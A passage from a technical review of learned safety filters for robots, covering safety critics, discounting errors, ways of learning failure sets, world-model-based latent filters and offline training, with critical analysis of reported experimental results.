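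*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) added a recovery policy that learns to minimise Q_fail and takes over whenever the proposed action's Q_fail exceeds ε. Both the critic and the recovery policy first learn from recordings of deliberate failures, such as driving the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where the robot had to pull one block out from among others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance.

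### Distant failures look unlikely

If failure is certain in n steps, Q_fail = γⁿ. SQRL's default settings are γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1. Since 0.7⁷ is about 0.08, the filter accepts actions that lead to certain failure seven or more steps later. Episodes for the four-legged robot in the SQRL experiments lasted 500 steps.

The exact discounted value multiplies the probability of each possible failure by γ raised to the number of steps until that failure, then adds the results, so it never exceeds the true probability of failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the two are equal at γ = 1, but they found that a γ close to 1 spread high values over so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states became hard to distinguish.

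At γ = 1, the equation can also have several solutions, as Xue (2024) shows in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*. One solution is always the constant 1, which would mean that failure is certain from every state. Xue replaces the equation with inequalities that require a function to be nonnegative everywhere, to be at least 1 in the failure set, and not to increase on average from one step to the next outside that set. The function's value at the starting state is then an upper bound on the true, undiscounted probability of failure. Verifying the inequalities at every state requires the distribution of disturbances, which a robot that learns from recordings does not have.

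### Whose failures the critic predicts

The equation for Q_fail does not select the best next action, so Q_fail depends on the policy that supplies a′. For example, a robot next to a ledge might follow an exploratory policy that steps off with probability 0.1 at each time step and otherwise stays put. With γ = 0.7, the exact value of staying put is about 0.13. A filter with ε = 0.1 therefore rejects staying put, although a robot that always stays put never falls. At γ = 1, staying put and stepping off both have the value 1, because a robot following the exploratory policy eventually falls whatever it does first. This may be one reason high discount factors blurred the critic in *Recovery RL*.

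Srinivasan and colleagues saw the problem and collected the critic's training data with the filter on, so that cautious actions would follow cautious ones. However, they report in their appendix that they still sampled the next action a′ in the critic's targets from the unfiltered policy. When they used filtered actions in the targets, the critic overestimated risk so much early in training that it rejected most safe actions. The trained critic therefore estimates neither the risk under the filter nor the lowest risk the robot could achieve.

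Srinivasan and colleagues' proof that SQRL keeps the discounted risk below ε relies on stronger assumptions. The critic must be exact, and the practice data must cover everything the robot meets later. Every state outside the failure set must also have an action that can lead to another such state. In a deterministic system, this means that failure can always be avoided from outside the failure set, so the unsafe set is no larger than the failure set and the main reason for a look-ahead filter disappears. They say that they rely on these assumptions only for the analysis.

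SQRL reduced failures in the experiments, but not enough to guarantee safety. While learning to walk faster in simulation, the four-legged robot fell in about 5% of episodes with SQRL and about three times as often without a safety critic. A simulated hand dropped a cube least often with SQRL, but an unfiltered policy became better at turning it.

*Recovery RL* measured the number of successes per failure. In simulation this ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as for the next best method, and in a camera-based task on a surgical robot arm it was 3 times as high, with only three runs per method. In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when failures occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the critic's alarm could at least be used to call a human. But the alarm may have come too late, as one would expect from the discounting, or the recovery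 policy may have chosen bad actions. The failure counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

The table compares the exact solutions of the discounted equations, with graded margins of ±1 for the values in the fourth column.

| Training target | Input needed | Meaning of the number | Value n steps before a certain outcome | Error from discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Failure margin | Lowest margin to come under the best actions | 1 − 2γⁿ before failure | Too optimistic |
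| Reach-avoid | Failure margin and target margin | Positive if the robot can arrive without failing | 2γⁿ − 1 before arrival | Too pessimistic |
| Reach-avoid probability | Failure label and target margin | Lower bound on one policy's chance of safe arrival | γⁿ before arrival | Too pessimistic |
| Safe arrival | Failure label and target label | Whether, and how soon, one policy arrives safely | γⁿ before arrival | Correct at threshold 0, too pessimistic above it |
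| Failure probability | Failure label | One policy's chance of failing | γⁿ before failure | Too optimistic |

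## Learning which states count as failures

Each of these training targets needs a failure label or a margin. One line of algebra is enough to define failure for a car avoiding a round obstacle, but for a robot handling a bag of sweets, people have to convey what failure means by labelling images, demonstrating safe behaviour, stopping the robot or describing what it should avoid. A network trained on this information doesn't always learn the failure set.

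### Labelled images

Nakamura and colleagues sort recorded images into safe and failed ones and train a small network ℓ(z) on their latent states. Training minimises

L = average over safe images of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} + average over failed images of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)}.

This is a hinge loss, which penalises an image unless its margin is on the correct side of zero by at least δ. With δ = 0.75, the loss for a safe image is 1.25 if its margin is −0.5, 0.25 if it is +0.5, and zero if it is +0.9. If δ were zero, the network could reach zero loss by outputting a margin of zero for every image, without distinguishing safe images from failures.

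In the Dubins car task, a program labels the images using the car's position in the simulator. For the bag, a person marks the images that show a spill. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that such labeling is far easier than scoring every frame by how close it is to failure. The method assumes that the image shows whether the robot has failed.

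If the network rates some failures as safe, the fallback policy may steer toward them because it seeks high values. This error does less harm when the failure lasts. Spilled sweets, for example, stay on the table, so later images still have negative margins and the states before the spill keep their negative values. But a car that clips an obstacle may be clear of it a few frames later, so missing a few labels can leave the whole failure undetected. If the network instead rates safe states as failures, V becomes negative at those states and at every state from which the robot can't avoid them.

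Correct labels on similar images can outweigh an isolated mistake. But the loss averages the images labelled safe and those labelled failed separately, so with 5,000 in the first group and 50 in the second, each image labelled failed has 100 times the weight of one labelled safe. A few safe images mislabelled as failures can therefore greatly distort what the network learns. Systematic mistakes are worse, since there are no correct labels on similar images to offset them. If the labeller always overlooks sweets that lie in shadow, the network will learn to overlook them too.

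### A margin that shows how close failure is

A classifier trained this way typically gives nearly the same positive margin to all safe states, and the margin jumps to a negative value at the edge of the failure set. In theory this is enough for a least-restrictive filter, which uses only the sign of the undiscounted V.

With discounting, the jump worsens the optimistic error described earlier. If failure is unavoidable in 100 steps and the margin stays at +1 until then, the state's discounted value at γ = 0.99 is about +0.27, so a filter with its threshold at zero accepts it. If the margin instead falls evenly from +1 to −1 over those 100 steps, the value is about −0.26 and the filter rejects the state. A jump also leaves most actions with similar scores until just before the failure, so a filter has trouble finding a small correction to a proposed action.

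Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues relate the steepness of V to that of the margin. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. Let L_ℓ and L_V be the constants of the margin and of the discounted value, and let L_f be the largest factor by which one time step can increase the distance between two states under the same action. If γL_f is below 1, then

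L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

The proof compares two states that are a distance D apart:

1. Their present margins differ by at most L_ℓD.
2. After the same action, the next states are at most L_fD apart, so their values differ by at most L_V L_f D.
3. If the present margin determines the minimum in the Bellman equation, the two values differ by at most L_ℓD. If the future determines it, they differ by at most (1 − γ)L_ℓD + γL_fL_VD. Solving L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_fL_V for L_V gives the second entry in the maximum.

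For γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1.005, the fraction is 0.01/0.00505, or about 1.98, so V can be at most about twice as steep as the margin. This bound is very sensitive to γ. At γ = 0.995, which the team used on the real robot, the same L_f gives a factor of 200.

There is no bound once γL_f reaches 1, which can easily happen with contact. A gripper that just catches the edge of the bag drags it along, but one that passes a millimetre higher leaves it behind, so two nearly identical states soon become very different.

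Even the Dubins car violates the condition in its usual units, metres for position and radians for heading. A step of 0.05 s can increase a small difference between two states by about 2.5%, because cars with slightly different headings drift apart, so γL_f is about 1.015 at γ = 0.99. Measuring the heading in tenths of a radian lowers L_f to about 1.0025 and restores the bound, although the car itself is unchanged. A latent space has no natural units, and Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold there.

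The theorem gives an upper bound, so it shows only that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value function when the condition holds. The paper interprets it as showing that a smooth margin is required, which does not follow from an upper bound. The theorem is still a good reason to train smoother margins.

Their training method needs no additional labels. It borrows a loss from Wasserstein GANs, image generators trained against a network that learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. The new loss has three parts:

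- One part raises the average margin of safe latent states and lowers that of failed ones.
- The gradient penalty draws random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states, and penalises the margin if its slope there differs from a chosen value β.
- The hinge loss with δ = 0 puts the zero of the margin at the edge of the failure set. Without it, adding a constant to every margin would leave the loss unchanged.

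If a safe and a failed latent state are 10 units apart and β = 0.1, the margin should change by about 1 along the line between them. The margin therefore measures nearness to failure by distance in the latent space. But a point halfway along the line may not be halfway to a spill, or correspond to any real situation.

In a simulated car task, the penalty cut the margin's largest one-step change from an average of 1.2 to 0.17. Classification accuracy, measured by the F1 score with safe states as the positive class, rose from 0.981 to 0.991. This improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, while the share of failed states that the classifier rated as safe rose from about 5% to about 7%.

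In tests on a robot lifting a bag of sweets, filters that adjust the proposed action prevented every spill with either kind of margin. In 60 trials with each margin, the robot completed 80% of lifts with the smooth margin and 38% with the ordinary one.

### Demonstrations of safe behaviour

An algorithm can learn a constraint from demonstrations without any recorded failures. For example, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns collision constraints for a quadcopter and a swimming robot this way.

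The general approach is inverse constraint learning. Suppose a driver crosses a forest by a winding route although a straight one would be quicker. If speed is all that the driver wants, something on the straight route must be off limits. A common algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while respecting the current guess at the constraint.
2. Train a classifier to tell the states that this policy visits from those that the expert visits. States that only the policy visits become part of the constraint.

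Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, this method recovers the unsafe set (another name for the backward reachable tube) rather than the locations of the trees. A driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting one is unavoidable. The best route that avoids the trees is therefore also the best route that avoids the whole unsafe set, so we cannot tell from demonstrations which of the two the driver meant to avoid.

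The proof also assumes that the expert acts with some randomness and visits every state outside the unsafe set, while an unconstrained learner visits every state. With positive meaning safe, the best classifier is then

c(s) = log( how often the expert visits s / how often the learner visits s ).

This is −∞ exactly on the states the expert never visits, which are the unsafe set. Real experts do not visit every safe state, so the classifier may label safe states they never needed to visit as unsafe. Demonstrations of many different tasks reduce this problem but don't remove it.

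Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle. One could change its speed and heading about twice as fast as the other. The algorithm learned from roughly 200 demonstrations per car, and the regions it learned resembled the unsafe sets computed on a grid. The team attributes the errors to gaps in the demonstrations. For the more agile car, the unsafe set was barely larger than the obstacle. Earlier studies mostly used agile systems, which may explain why they appeared to recover the failure set.

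Learning the unsafe set instead of the failure set does no harm if the filter protects the same machine the set was learned from. That machine can stay outside the unsafe set forever from any state outside it, so treating the unsafe set as the failure set and computing the unsafe set from it gives the same set.

A constraint learned from one machine can be too strict for another. A car that brakes at 1 m/s² needs three times the stopping distance of one that brakes at 3 m/s², so a constraint learned from the first would keep the second three times as far from the wall as necessary. Transfer from a very agile machine works better, since its unsafe set is almost the failure set. Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning a constraint from each of several machines and keeping only the states that all of them avoid, which should approximate the failure set.

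In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) use another kind of demonstration, actions that a safety filter has already corrected. Robots watch one another and use their knowledge of how such a filter works to infer the constraints behind the corrections. This inference provably converges under stated conditions.

### Stopping the robot

A person can also watch the robot and end a run when the robot becomes unsafe. This takes less effort than labelling every frame and less skill than steering the robot back to safety. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) turns such stops into a warning system that can trigger a backup mode. The method compares new states with their nearest neighbours among the recorded ones and calibrates the comparison without setting any data aside.

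A simple version shows why no separate calibration set is necessary. Suppose a person has stopped 19 runs. The system computes the distance from each stopping state to the nearest of the other 18, and sets r to the largest of these distances. It then warns whenever a new state is within r of any recorded stop. If the person would also have stopped at the new state, and all 20 states are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the most isolated, meaning the farthest from its nearest neighbor. The system misses the new state only if that state is more isolated than all the others, so the probability of a miss is at most 1 in 20.

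The system can still give frequent false warnings, because a single unusual stop makes r large and the system then warns over a wide region around every stop.

The stops also mark the failure set only approximately. A cautious person may stop the arm when the bag starts to tip, while a slower person may stop it only once the sweets are sliding. The learned region can therefore include states from which the robot could still have recovered, or leave out some from which it couldn't.

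### An example image

A classifier trained to recognise spills is of no use if the owner now wants to keep objects out of one corner of the table. With *AnySafe*, a method by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, the user shows the filter an image of the outcome to avoid. The margin is

ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim(z, z_c),

where z_c is the latent state for the user's image. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and is the cosine of the angle between the two latent states after a small network, the failure projector, has transformed them. The failure set contains every state whose margin is at or below a threshold τ.

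The projector learns from pairs of images with known similarity scores. In the car task, the score depends on how far apart the car's positions are. In a table-sweeping task, it depends on the positions of the objects in the image. These scores require more information than yes-or-no labels. For the bag of sweets, somebody would have to define how similar two spills are.

Agrawal and colleagues set τ by applying conformal calibration to the margins of held-out image pairs that the user would count as the same failure. During training, any recorded image can serve as the one to avoid, so the critic and the fallback policy both take z_c as an input.

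The filter can compare V with any threshold τ without retraining the critic, because subtracting τ from the margin subtracts τ from every value, with or without discounting. However, the conformal guarantee applies only to the similarity margin, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the learned V adds little error.

The method was tested on a simulated Dubins car with 50 different constraint images. It was compared with filters trained for one fixed obstacle in the middle and with filters that received the exact state. The third column gives the share of runs in which the fallback policy avoided failure from a state where that was possible.

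| Filter | Unsafe states rated as safe | Fallback stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Exact state, fixed obstacle | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| Exact state, any obstacle | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| Images, fixed obstacle, classifier | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| Images, fixed obstacle, similarity margin | 8.0% | 90.4% |
| *AnySafe* | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| *AnySafe* without projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues describe *AnySafe* as comparable to the specialised filter. This is true of the fallback policy, but *AnySafe* missed twice as many unsafe states as the fixed classifier. Adaptability does not seem to be the cause, since a similarity margin for one fixed obstacle did almost as badly.

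Calibration changed the size of the failure set as intended. For desired radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. However, the car still entered the failure set in about one run in ten.

Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeps on a real robot arm that pushed objects across a table towards regions shown in the constraint images. With *AnySafe*, the objects were too close to the forbidden region less than 2% of the time. The team compared it with a filter that had three fixed classifiers and used the one for the nearest region. That filter failed to detect a forbidden region between two of the regions its classifiers covered, but *AnySafe* handled it. They assume, however, that the user's image resembles something in the world model's training data.

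### A sentence

Language would be the most convenient way to state a constraint. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a critic that takes a sentence such as "avoid the milk box" along with the camera images. The pre-trained robot model π0.5 turns both into one latent vector. In the simulated tests, a robot arm had to move a block or wipe a patch of dirt without touching the named objects. The task policy had no information about the constraint.

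| Filter | Collisions, moving | Success, moving | Collisions, wiping | Dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| One filter per object, images | 56% | 54% | 58% | 6% |
| Language filter, images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |
| Language filter, exact positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |

The language filter reduced collisions but left far too many for practical use, and wiping almost stopped. Collisions still occurred in nearly half of the runs when a language filter received the exact position of every object, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

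The filter did respond to the wording of the constraint. When the task policy steered the arm towards an object in the block-moving scenes, the arm touched it in 74% of runs if the constraint didn't mention it and 26% if it did. For objects absent from the filter's training, the rates were 60% and 52%, so naming the object made little difference. The filter transferred better in a stacking task, where the constraint named the colour of the next block. With three blocks, the arm picked only correct ones in 80% of runs with familiar colours and 82% with new ones. With four blocks, the rate was 64% with familiar colours and 44% with new ones.

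The margin that defined failures in this training came from distances in the simulator rather than from language, because vision-language models, which answer questions about images, proved too unreliable as labellers. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of these models on 250 images with a failure and 250 without. A failure meant that something had touched, moved or tipped a named object.

The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the failures and classified 95.2% of the safe images correctly. GPT-5.5 detected 52.8% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% but also reported a failure in 64.4% of the safe images, and several smaller models rated nearly every image as safe. The test is hard because a single image may not show that an object has moved. Even so, if these models labeled the training data for a classifier, many failures would be marked as safe.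 If a model consistently misses the same kind of failure, using it to label more images will not correct the error.

Other work uses language or vision-language models without having them label each frame. Tabbara and colleagues describe a navigation system by Santos and colleagues in which such a model updates a map of forbidden areas and a conventional solver recomputes the unsafe set. This keeps the solver's accuracy but only works for problems small enough to solve on a grid. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) learns about safety from videos of people and takes its initial assumptions from a vision-language model.

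### Pre-trained vision networks

Several of these classifiers build on a vision network that others have trained on a large image collection. For the bag task, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues use DINOv3, a general-purpose network of this kind, without changing it. This lets them process every recorded image once, store the results, and train the world model on them in about 12 hours on one graphics card. To do this, they gave up image augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image to make a network work better in new conditions.

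DINOv3 divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The margin network receives only the average of these descriptions, so if a stray sweet changes the description of one patch, the average changes by 1/256 as much. The average evidently retained enough information for the bag task, where the filters prevented every spill. Tabbara and colleagues also average the output of their vision-language network, and they suspect that this contributes to their high collision rates. A learned weighting of the parts of the output improved several of their results but required much more memory.

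General-purpose features also do not measure similarity in the way a safety constraint needs. When Agrawal and colleagues compared images of the sweeping task directly through DINOv2, an earlier version of the same network, the safety values were of little use. The projector solved this by keeping the features that matter for the comparison, such as position. But in the car task, a filter that used only the projected features for both the current state and the constraint stayed safe in 50.4% of runs, compared with 92.4% for one that used the original latent states. The projection had discarded the car's heading, which the filter needs to steer away from the obstacle, because heading does not affect whether the car has hit it.

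## Training a safety critic inside a world model

A classifier supplies the margin, but the critic still has to learn what leads to a spill, and learning this on a real arm would require many spilled bags. Nakamura and colleagues instead train the critic and the fallback policy on rollouts generated by the world model, so the only real failures are those already recorded.

### The algorithm

Their method, the latent safety filter, has six steps:

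1. Record observations and actions from the robot, including failures.
2. Train a world model on the recordings.
3. Train the failure classifier ℓ(z) on latent states from labelled images.
4. Freeze the world model and generate imagined rollouts with it. Each rollout starts from the encoding of a randomly chosen recorded observation.
5. After each imagined step, update the critic with the discounted target of Fisac and colleagues, taking the margin from the classifier and the next state from the world model. If actions are continuous, train an actor as well.
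6. Freeze the critic and the fallback policy, and use them to filter any task policy.

The recordings must contain failures because the classifier needs examples of both failures and safe outcomes, and because a world model trained on recordings without spills is unlikely to predict one correctly. Random and careless behaviour is useful too, because the critic has to compare good actions with bad ones.

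In their simulations, Nakamura and colleagues use a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which carries information forward from earlier images and predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, give a training objective for such models that amounts to minimising

L = sum over t of [ −log p(o_t | z_t) + KL( E(z_t | o_1, …, o_t) ‖ f(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) ) ].

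The first term is large if a decoder network cannot reconstruct the observation o_t from the latent state. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probability distribution over latent states that the encoder E infers given the new image differs from the one that the dynamics f predicted beforehand. If the same action sometimes leads to different results, the dynamics can lower this penalty by spreading their prediction over several next states. The spread then reflects factors that the camera does not capture, such as how oily a spatula is.

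For the real arm, the team used DINO-WM, a world model that is built on the pre-trained network DINOv2 and predicts a single next state instead of a distribution.

The two versions also use the failure labels at different stages. In the car task, the classifier was trained together with the world model, while on the real arm it was trained afterwards. Mootz and colleagues group later designs by the same choice and add a third group, which trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. Training the classifier afterwards lets the designer change the definition of failure without retraining the world model.

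### Short rollouts from real starting points

Each rollout starts from an encoded observation. A latent state has hundreds of numbers, and most combinations of them correspond to no scene, so starting from an arbitrary vector would train the critic on situations that cannot occur. Each step after the first relies on the model's own previous prediction, so later states may still not match a real scene. In the car task, Nakamura and colleagues therefore stop each rollout after 25 steps and start again from another recorded observation.

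The car covers 1.25 m in those 25 steps. In the head-on example at 1 m from the obstacle, it reached its lowest margin after 14 steps, so one rollout is long enough to run from the edge of the unsafe set to the collision.

The critic can also predict failures beyond the end of any single rollout. If one rollout ends where another begins, the value at the end of the first reflects what happened in the second, and updates pass that value back through the first. This works only if the recordings cover the states in between and γ is high enough for a distant failure to affect the value. The team's settings include γ = 0.9999, which is high enough for failures thousands of steps ahead. Training converges slowly at that setting, but imagined steps take little compute, so the critic can train on many of them.

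The frozen world model also limits what the critic can learn. Even a perfect solution would describe only the imagined world, and Nakamura and colleagues say any assurance holds only relative to the data behind the world model and the classifier. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) accordingly classes such filters as empirical safeguards. In *When World Models Lie*, a retrained version of the filter failed to prevent a collision after a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings.

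### Earlier methods with learned latent states

Safety checks on latent states are older than this filter. Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LS3*, trained a classifier to recognise latent states from which a robot had previously completed its task. These states formed the safe set, since a robot there can avoid trouble by finishing the job as before. At each step, the robot imagined many short action sequences and looked for plans that met two conditions:

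- no state along the way was likely to violate a constraint;
- the last state was likely to lie in the safe set.

It executed the first action of the best such plan, then planned again.

A state can be safe even if a run that passed through it later failed. Wilcox and colleagues therefore trained the classifier to predict the larger of two numbers: a label for whether the state belonged to a successful run, and the classifier's discounted output at the next state. This is also a Bellman equation, and it passes credit backwards from states that have led to success.

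Wilcox and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks with ten training runs each. In the hardest task, pushing three blocks in turn, the robot succeeded in 64.8% of all training episodes, compared with 36.6% when it planned without the safe set. Violations fell only from 12.2% to 10.7% with the safe set. A robot trained with *Recovery RL* had fewer violations, 5.4%, but also succeeded less often, in 46.6% of episodes. They attribute its lower violation rate to the robot spending less time near the constraints. The results are stronger evidence that the safe set speeds up learning than that it improves safety.

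*LS3* treats a state as safe if the robot has learned to finish one particular task from it. This safe set grows as the robot practises, but it excludes harmless states that no successful run has visited. A latent safety filter is meant to include every state from which failure is avoidable, so it can work with a task policy created after the filter was trained.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, trained a policy that handles the task and the constraint together. Following earlier image-based methods such as LAMBDA and Safe SLAC, they limited the expected total cost J_C to a budget b, where unsafe steps add to the cost. The policy maximises

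J_R − λ(J_C − b),

where J_R is the expected total reward and λ is a penalty weight that training raises when the cost exceeds the budget. One version of *SafeDreamer* trains this policy on imagined rollouts of 15 steps. Another also plans in the world model at every step. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation and movement tasks.

This method works well for one known task, but a new task needs a new policy, which has to keep interacting with the environment while it learns. A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can also allow rare disasters. A policy with a 1% chance of 50 unsafe steps has an expected total of 0.5, which is within a limit of 1.

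### Averaging over random outcomes

The latent safety filter has a similar weakness. If the world model predicts a distribution over next states, the Bellman equation needs a single number for each action, and Nakamura and colleagues use the average:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(ẑ′)] }.

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading to a state with value +1 and a 10% chance of leading to a state with value −1, from which failure is certain. The average value is 0.8, so a filter with a threshold of zero accepts the action.

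If margins are exactly ±1 and there is no discounting, V is −1 in a failed state and otherwise equals the average next value under the best action. So V = 1 − 2P, where P is the lowest probability of failure any policy can achieve, and the filter accepts every action with P below 50%. For example, six consecutive steps with a 10% risk of failure each have a combined risk of 47%, which still gives a slightly positive value.

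A threshold of 0.98 would limit the failure probability P to 1%, but a learned critic is rarely accurate to a few hundredths. With graded margins, the tolerated risk also depends on their scale. For example, an action that yields +3 with probability 0.3 and −1 with probability 0.7 has an average margin of +0.2, so a filter with a threshold of zero accepts it even though it will probably fail.

Nakamura and colleagues mention two more cautious replacements for the average. The first draws N next states from the world model and uses the worst. With N = 10, a critic that learns the average of many such worst-case values rejects the ±1 gamble once its risk exceeds about 6.7%, because ten draws then include a failure more than half the time. The second, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst outcomes. If it averages the worst tenth, it rejects the gamble once the risk exceeds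 5%.

Seo and Bajcsy tested these options on the Dubins car with two kinds of disturbance. In one, the steering command randomly changed sign, so a left turn became a right turn. In the other, the car drifted by up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. They also tested their own method, LUCID, which trains an opponent to pick the worst next state that still looks plausible.

| Treatment of random outcomes | Steering flips: unsafe states rated safe | Steering flips: runs that failed | Drift: unsafe states rated safe | Drift: runs that failed |
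|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.0% | 11.4% | 33.7% | 21.8% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 11.8% | 6.1% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| Worst of ten | 2.6% | 6.1% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 2.1% |

The average did worst on every measure in the table. Some of its errors are due to the test's strict standard, which counts a state as unsafe if any possible sequence of disturbances leads to failure. But the average also had the most failed runs. Worst-of-ten missed the fewest unsafe states but rejected 16.2% of the safe ones under drift, compared with 2.3% for LUCID.

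Drawing a few samples helped much less when an arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. Seo and Bajcsy varied the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness without telling the robot. One task policy failed in 54% of runs both without a filter and with a filter that used the average. Using the worst of ten samples instead lowered this to 50%, and LUCID lowered it to 19%. When the physics stayed fixed, the filter that used the average cut failures from 56% to 39%, but the worst-of-ten filter cut them only to 54%. Ten samples evidently cover too few of the possible outcomes in a large latent space, and a more cautious formula did not reliably reduce failures.

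The problem remains when a world model predicts a single next state, even though there is no average to take. If a bag sometimes slips and sometimes holds, a network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict something in between, so the critic trains on a future that never happens.

### The car compared with the exact answer

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on the Dubins car without disturbances. They collected 2,000 recordings of the car taking random actions for up to 100 steps. Each observation contained an image from above and the car's heading, so the latent filter only had to infer the car's position from the image. For comparison, they trained a second critic on the true state, with the true dynamics and margin. Both critics used the same reinforcement learning software and settings.

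Comparing the sign of each critic with the exact solution on a grid gave an F1 score of 0.984 for the latent critic and 0.987 for the critic given the true state. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe states caught. A score computed over the whole state space can overstate how accurate both critics are near the edge of the unsafe set, because most states lie far from that edge and are easy to classify.

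The test of the fallback policy is more demanding. The team let each policy drive from 250 starting states where the exact solution can keep the car safe. The latent policy succeeded from 240 of them, and the policy given the true state succeeded from 246.

An exact solution would have scored 250, so reinforcement learning caused some failures even with perfect information about the state. The latent policy failed ten times, compared with four for the policy that had perfect state information. If the two policies were equally good and the starts were independent, a gap this large would appear in nearly one comparison in five, so the world model may have caused few or no additional failures in this task. The later *AnySafe* experiments, again with one fixed obstacle, found a gap of about five percentage points, which suggests a somewhat larger effect.

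Random driving in a small arena is close to ideal training data. To test poorer coverage, Nakamura and colleagues also trained on recordings with a biased choice of actions. The Dubins geometry shows why missing actions matter. Suppose a car's recordings contain left turns but hardly any right turns, and the centre of the obstacle lies 0.3 m to the left of the car's line of travel. The car can still avoid the obstacle by turning right when the centre is 0.69 m ahead along that line, but a left turn has to start when the centre is 1.2 m ahead. If the world model underestimates how tightly the car can turn right, the filter may intervene half a metre too early. If it overestimates this, the filter may intervene too late for either turn to work. More recordings of left turns would not correct either error.

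### Lifting a block in clutter

The second simulated task has no simple exact solution. An arm had to lift a block surrounded by other objects, which it was allowed to touch, push and tilt but not topple. A collision-avoidance filter would be of little use, since the arm cannot lift the block without touching the other objects.

The team compared the latent filter with a critic trained with the SQRL loss to estimate the probability of failure. They tested that critic at two thresholds and ran each filter 50 times.

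| Filter | Runs with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 50 | 36% |
| SQRL, looser threshold | 14 of 50 | 28% |
| SQRL, stricter threshold | 11 of 50 | 22% |
| Latent safety filter | 10 of 50 | 20% |

The stricter SQRL filter had only one more violation than the latent filter, but it was so conservative that it left 70% of the lifts unfinished. This comparison supports Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that the latent filter prevents failures while interfering less with the task.

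The evidence on violations alone is weaker. If the latent filter had no effect, a difference as large as 18 violations against 10 would occur in about 12% of such comparisons. The difference from the looser SQRL threshold is smaller still, and reliably detecting a true difference between 28% and 20% would take about 440 runs per filter. These estimates treat all runs as independent. If every filter started from the same 50 scenes, a paired comparison could be more sensitive.

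One lift in five still toppled something. The totals don't show whether the critic failed to detect the danger, the fallback policy chose a bad action, or the world model mispredicted how the objects would push against each other.

### The bag of sweets

On the real arm, the task was to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The team recorded 1,300 trajectories, of which 1,000 used random actions, 150 were safe demonstrations and 150 were demonstrations that spilled sweets. Labelling took about two and a half hours, or seven seconds per trajectory. The team did not have to demonstrate recoveries from dangerous positions, because the fallback policy learned to recover inside the world model.

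Nakamura and colleagues then used the same filter to supervise a person using a joystick and, separately, two policies learned from demonstrations, one good and one poor. They report that it corrected the person's dangerous movements and did not interfere with the good policy. With the poor policy, the share of runs with a spill fell from about 73% to about 27%.

Each condition had 15 runs, so these figures correspond to 11 spills without the filter and 4 with it, a 63.6% reduction. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in about 3% of such comparisons, so the result is good evidence that the filter helped this policy.

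It is much weaker evidence of how often the filter fails. Four spills in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 55%. Even if the filter had prevented every spill, 15 runs could not have ruled out a true spill rate as high as 18%. For the good policy, a modest loss of performance could easily go undetected in so few runs.

The filter worked with bags of other colours and against a changed background, neither of which appeared in its training data, but it failed with a bag of M&M's. A new brand can change how the sweets look and how they and their packaging move, so the failure could come from the encoder, the classifier or the latent dynamics. A person would expect a bag of M&M's to spill much like a bag of Skittles, but the filter was trained on 1,300 recordings of one product and has no such general knowledge beyond what its pre-trained vision network supplies.

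## Training safety critics directly on logged data

A safety critic can learn from a fixed set of recordings alone, without a simulator, a world model or further trials, because each recorded step contains everything needed to compute the training target. A critic trained this way doesn't learn a world model's mistakes, such as mispredicting how a bag tips. This approach is called offline reinforcement learning, and its main difficulty is judging actions that don't appear in the recordings.

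### Why untried actions look safe

The target for a recorded step includes the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′. The recordings usually contain only one or a few actions at s′, so the network has to extrapolate the values of the others. Some of these estimates are too high and some too low, and taking the maximum favors the ones that are too high.

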